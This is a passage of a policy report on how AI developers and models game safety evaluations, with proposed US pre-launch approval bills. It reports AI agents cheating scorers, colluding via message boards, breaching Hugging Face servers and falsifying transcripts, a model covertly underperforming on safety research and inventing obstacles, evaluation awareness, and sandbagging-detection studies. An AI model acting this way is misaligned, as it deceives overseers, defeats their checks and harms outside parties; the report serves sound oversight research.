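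Training on known tests can raise a model's score without improving the model much. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Increasing the share of this data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a closely related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. A developer that knew the questions in a safety test could similarly train its model to refuse those questions and few others.

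After approval, a developer can avoid a new review by calling a major change minor. California requires large developers to publish a report before deploying a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, and the developer is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial.

Finally, a developer can skip a test whose results might bring new duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of dangers when no rule requires them to keep any. It adds that lawyers commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in writing. In the EU, not knowing about a danger does not fully protect a developer, because the Commission can fine companies for negligence as well as for intentional breaches.

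### How three older deceptions came to light

#### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with a "defeat device", according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and reduced its pollution during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

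The official tests didn't reveal this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. Volkswagen first denied using the software, then admitted it in September 2015, more than six years after the first of these cars went on sale. The $4.3 billion consisted of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.5 billion civil settlement. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees.

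#### Ranbaxy's drug data

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave the FDA false dates for its stability tests, which check whether a drug stays effective and safe in storage. It was supposed to run some of these tests months apart but ran them on the same day or within a few days of each other.

A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, exposed the fraud. He had examined Ranbaxy's data in 2004 for an internal review, left the next year and then contacted the FDA. In 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, including making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million in total. Thakur received about $48 million of this under a US law that rewards people who report fraud against the government. The case took about eight years, even with an insider's help.

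#### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing wanted the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to approve the 737 MAX with only light extra training for pilots who already flew older 737s. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In November 2016, two Boeing technical pilots learned that a new flight-control system could operate at much lower speeds than the company had told the FAA. They did not tell the FAA officials who were deciding on pilot training. Those officials agreed to leave the system out of their training report, and pilots' manuals did not describe it.

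The officials learned of the change only after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that the two pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted the more senior pilot of fraud in 2022, and a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in 2025.

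In these cases, outside researchers, an employee and a fatal crash exposed what the regulators' normal checks had missed. This suggests that a regulator should look for evidence from outside the approval process, especially from former employees and from products already in use. The cases don't give a value for p, because nobody can count the companies that were never caught.

### The record in AI

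#### The special version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced on his technology blog, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score briefly put Meta in second place, but it came from a version that the public could not download.

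The site's operator, LMArena, confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It described the entry as a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. AI News reported that when LMArena tested the public version, several older rivals did better, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

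The evidence therefore proves that Meta advertised a score from a different version, but not that it broke a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares the episode with Volkswagen's software because both companies' products did better in a test than in normal use. However, Meta disclosed part of what it had done, while Volkswagen concealed its software completely.

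Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later went further, saying that results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His statement matters because he held a senior position, but he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

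#### Picking the best score

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. The team counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit of publishing only the best of several scores, researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably chance, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit. With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

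Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes in the same ranking. They also couldn't see the final scores of Meta's private models. The study is good evidence that the rules allowed selective reporting and that companies tested many private versions, but it does not show which scores Meta discarded or why.

A developer wants a high score on a public ranking but would usually want a low one on a test for dangerous capabilities. It could use the same methods to raise or lower a score. The incentive may be stronger in a safety test, since a bad result can delay the launch.

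#### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI and the Australian government said it had not accessed personal information.

Australian government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* give the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The government learned how serious the incident was only over the following days, and the prime minister's office heard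 about it on 19 September.

OpenAI said it had wanted to understand the facts first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". Australia's investigation would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

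The documents prove a delay, but there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email, so OpenAI could have said nothing. But it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while the Australian government still didn't know. Nothing published connects the launch to the delay. Even so, a regulator deciding whether to approve a new OpenAI model that week would have wanted to know that one of the company's agents had recently broken into a government website.

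Existing reporting rules might not have helped. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition mostly covers theft of model weights, deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. A break-in that injured nobody would probably not qualify. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents in Australia.

### Remedies and their limits

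| Form of gaming | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding bad results | Complete test logs, penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers | A company can leave runs out of the logs, and few employees may know |
| Submitting a different version | Comparing hashes of the tested and released weights, and testing the product as an ordinary customer | Filters and tools can differ even if the weights match |
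| Weak elicitation | Government testers choose the tools and the token limit | Testers may have only a few days |
| Training on known tests | Secret tests that change often | The developer may be able to record the questions |
| Calling a major change minor | A legal list of changes that need a new review, and unannounced tests after launch | Short tests can miss important changes |
| Not testing for a danger | A duty to test for listed dangers and keep the results | The list will omit dangers that nobody has foreseen |

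#### Keeping a test secret

If a test runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions and use them to train its next model. EU rules partly address this by letting the European Commission order a provider to switch off any logging that would record its testers' access. The Commission can also request the weights or access to the computers that run the model, and the provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. But officials still have to check that the logging is off, unless they hold the weights and run the model themselves.

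#### Penalties for false statements

Penalties make lying riskier, but they work poorly against superficial tests or weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities, because the company may never say anything false. Time limits can also protect a company whose false statement takes years to discover. The European Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends, and the Commission can restart the period by taking steps such as requesting documents, up to a limit of about ten years. A single false filing that nobody investigated for six years would escape a fine.

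#### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal a discarded result that an inspector would never think to ask for. California bans retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, once an employee shows that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

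However, the law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and many other employees. An engineer who builds the test software might see that someone had deleted a bad run and have no protection for reporting it. Luskin also criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The law offers no reward comparable to the one Thakur received for exposing Ranbaxy.

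The EU's general whistleblower law protects more people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and suppliers. It has covered suspected breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to the German trade publication Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove the dismissal was unrelated to the report. Independent researchers without a contract with the company don't automatically get this protection.

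The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. A whistleblower bill that would protect current and former employees and contractors has been before Congress since May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed up its passage in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

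Whistleblower protection works only if someone knows about the problem. A company can divide the work so that very few people see the full results, and if it never runs a test, employees have no results to reveal. Many employees also own shares in their company, so a report that damages it may cost them a lot of money even if nobody retaliates.

#### Testing after launch

Unannounced tests of the public product are the closest equivalent to measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. A regulator can open ordinary accounts, repeat some of the original tests and compare the results. This can reveal whether the company has loosened its filters or released a model that does much worse than the one it submitted. The accounts need to look like those of real customers, or the company could give them a safer version.

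Outside researchers could do some of this work too, but a developer may close their accounts because attacking safeguards usually breaks its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the testers follow established practices.

Testing through ordinary accounts is less useful for finding dangerous capabilities because the developer's filters stay on. Testers would have to ask the developer to switch them off, which would reveal that a test is under way. Testers can avoid this problem once the model's weights are published, but by then the public has the weights too.

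## Can the model itself behave differently under inspection?

Some models recognise tests and act differently in them, so a developer can submit the right model, report every run and still give the regulator a misleading result. Penalties for false statements don't help if nobody at the company has made one, so the inspector has to look for this behaviour in the model itself.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way without it. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test, and a model can do this without its developer's involvement. In a scoring exploit, a model gets a higher score by using flaws in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task.

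Researchers have seen evaluation awareness and scoring exploits in frontier models that nobody had trained to behave this way. There is less evidence of sandbagging, and most of it comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. One exception is a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which sandbagged in 14 of 600 runs of an artificial scenario in experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research. No model is publicly known to have hidden a dangerous ability from government testers without being trained or told to.

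### How often models notice a test

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. According to Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), this rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI later found that, during training meant to improve their abilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how they would be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls this metagaming. One likely reason is that this training rewards high scores, and thinking about the grader often helps a model earn them.

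A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so Anthropic also examines its internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected the model's awareness of the test to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the post that reports these figures, objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse.

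Chinese models also notice tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Do models behave better when they notice?

Models sometimes behave differently under inspection. A 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Training against scheming cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the study also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) therefore warned that growing awareness of tests might have distorted the results.

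A small experiment in November 2026 found a similar effect. A researcher gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls it very tentative.

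Other models behave worse in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

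The researchers attribute this to models often misidentifying the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it identified the test as one of resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the sample of six models was small.

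Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme example by training a version of Claude on the worst test environments it could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model readily cheated on benchmarks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to help with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

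An inspector therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test.

### When a model exploits the scoring

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same testing software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

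The result depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a regulator had set a 24-hour limit, Sol would have been below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

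METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also thinks that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers could get different cheating rates from the same model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model that it called highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in.

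Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started what became the main message board there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

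Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to change the target software, falsify their records or tamper with the scoring. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the original cheat would have worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

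#### From cheating to an attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day the agents discovered a way to read data from the company's servers, then began running their own code on them and moving deeper into its systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which slowed on 12 July when many of the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

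Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it because they thought the cheating research would be widely useful and because they tended to help their peers.

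A tester who looked only at the ExploitGym scores would have missed all of this. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 20% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, the agent showed clear interest in tampering with the record. In about 7%, it made the record show a command it had not run, or output the command had not produced. Every case the investigators found was a small trial, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But larger falsifications would have been harder to spot, so the true share may be higher. An inspector who relies on transcripts needs copies from a system the model can't reach.

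OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not run the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, and did not examine how its behaviour arose in training.

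OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. A better test came in September, when a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

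California's attorney general has cited the incident in a lawsuit against OpenAI and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, described it as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that claim.

### Hidden underperformance

After OpenAI started using GPT-6 Astra, researchers there noticed that it did some safety research badly. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two.

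In most of the original work sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. In the coding experiment, most of the gap remained after researchers excluded open refusals and runs whose reasoning revealed a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams offered a simpler explanation, that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly.

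Many tests for dangerous capabilities involve hacking or biology tasks that a safety-trained model has learned to avoid. If the model quietly made a poor attempt instead of refusing, an inspector could wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability. Developers can supply a version trained not to refuse, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this training may remove only the open refusals and leave the hidden underperformance.

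In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes a more worrying possibility from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which is that a misaligned model could score badly on purpose to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Researchers have not shown that a released model does this, but Astra has some of the necessary ability, since it could underperform without detection when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI wrote in its system card, quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

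### What inspectors can do about it

#### Make the test look like real use

Tests built from real work are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI builds them by removing identifying details from past conversations and having a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, and more often in traditional tests. The researchers also used the simulations to predict how often a model would misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

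Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because another model has to invent the tools' replies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Past conversations also contain few examples of rare, serious failures. A government tester would need the developer's customer data, or a realistic substitute, to use the method. Realism can also create risks, as when UK AISI gave models live internet access and they attacked a real software project.

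#### Read the reasoning

Much of the best evidence about these behaviours, including the Hugging Face agents' motives, has come from models' written reasoning. This reasoning is useful as evidence only while models write down what influences them. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning text, since a model penalised for admitting bad behaviour may learn to stop admitting it. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the system card Mowshowitz quotes.

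#### Look inside the model, or train it further

UK AISI, the AI safety group FAR.AI and Anthropic compared several methods for detecting deliberate underperformance in an exercise published in December 2025. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not trained to underperform but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could make them look suspicious. A second team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

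In the first phase, this team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it got two of five right, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

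Transcripts and prompts failed because the sandbaggers closely imitated a weaker model. The probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct answer from a test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability on it. But some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

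Training that restores the ability may be enough for an inspector who wants to know what a model can do, even if it remains unclear why the model did badly before. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now. The inspector needs permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on, and that answer could be hard to get for a task that no expert has solved. Training on tasks where the model was not sandbagging did not work. The models deliberately trained to sandbag may also have been easier to fix than a model that underperforms without such training, and ten models across a practice round and the main exercise are too few to give a reliable success rate.

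#### Search with other models

OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour. They change the task, watch the model's response and try again. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This approach covers far more situations than people could write by hand, but OpenAI has not published how many known faults the auditors miss.

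### What a clean result can still show

A model that knows it is being tested can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks, so this awareness casts more doubt on reassuring capability results than on alarming ones. When a model fails a dangerous task, testers can train it further on correct answers. If it still fails, they can be more confident that it wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

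How much a clean result should reassure a regulator depends on how often a sandbagger would get one. Suppose a share *s* of models sandbag, a sandbagger passes the check with probability *m*, and an honest model passes with probability *h*. The chance that a model which has passed is a sandbagger is

*s* × *m* ÷ (*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *h*)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of sandbagging (*s*), a sandbagging model has a 20% chance of passing the check (*m*), and any other model has a 90% chance of passing (*h*). With these invented values, a pass lowers the chance that the model is sandbagging from 10% to 2.4%. If sandbagging models recognise the check and pass it 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9%. Nobody has good estimates of these values for frontier models, so a regulator can't yet calculate how much reassurance a pass provides.

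Clean results on behaviour tests can still help compare models. In OpenAI's study of warnings, models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, even though the test overstated how often models would ignore warnings. A regulator could use such a test to detect that a new model is worse than the last one, but should not read the score as the failure rate customers will see. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after launch, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

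METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before launch can't settle whether they had, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Apollo is due to examine part of this question during its four months at OpenAI, using unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. It will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

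## Should a launch wait for government approval?

No American law makes developers wait for approval before they launch an AI model, but by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several ways to change that. Some people want the government to review every powerful model before launch, while others want testing to stay voluntary. Under a middle position, auditors would monitor developers all year and the government could intervene in an emergency. The strictest proposals would require permission before a developer trains a model.

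### The proposals

#### Compulsory review before launch

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its release and again after a substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

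The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could launch if the government missed its deadline. Similarly, a company in the United States can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the FDA objects. Gottheimer says his bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

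The idea predates this bill. In the previous Congress, a Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would send models to the Energy Department before deployment.

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes regulating AI companies as well as their models. Under her plan, Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Lina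 Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business.

#### Voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing think officials can learn what they need without being able to block new products. President Trump's June order takes this approach, and in September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

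The libertarian magazine Reason's main concern is lost innovation. Its article *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) argues that fewer people will try to advance the technology if the Energy Department can nationalise a company whose product is too good. Such a power would be a serious deterrent, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill asks the department to prepare options for Congress, which could include nationalisation. A 30-day review with no threat of seizure would discourage investors much less.

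#### Continuous audit with power to intervene

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual independent audit. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which could examine their unredacted records at any time.

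The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve, for example, a weapon or a model escaping control. If the verifier found that such a risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release.

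Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill with the same damage figures but a weaker role for officials. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after some AI safety advocates reacted furiously, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

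Senate leaders held separate talks about requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

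#### Permission before training

Supporters of training licences argue that a launch review comes too late for a model that could escape or be stolen. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed licences for large training runs in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. A licence would let officials check the developer's security and containment before the model is trained. The Ban Superintelligence Act would go further by prohibiting the most advanced systems rather than licensing them.

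Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow development, though not necessarily through permits. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. A 30-day review would provide much less time. Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to developers and coordinating across the industry and with other governments, including authoritarian ones.

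### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Stage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Before release and after substantial modifications | Introduced 10 November; in House committees |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Development, internal use or release | Introduced 23 July; under revision |
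| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Circulated to lawmakers; revision promised |
| Senate talks | The government, subject to court challenge | Before release | Stalled in late September |
| National AI Charter Act | A new federal authority | Before release of high-risk systems; companies also need a charter | A framework, not an introduced bill |

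LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By then, the Senate talks were running out of time before the election. At the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

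The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would override state laws on frontier AI audits and incident reporting, including the Illinois audits due to start in 2028. Trahan's version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

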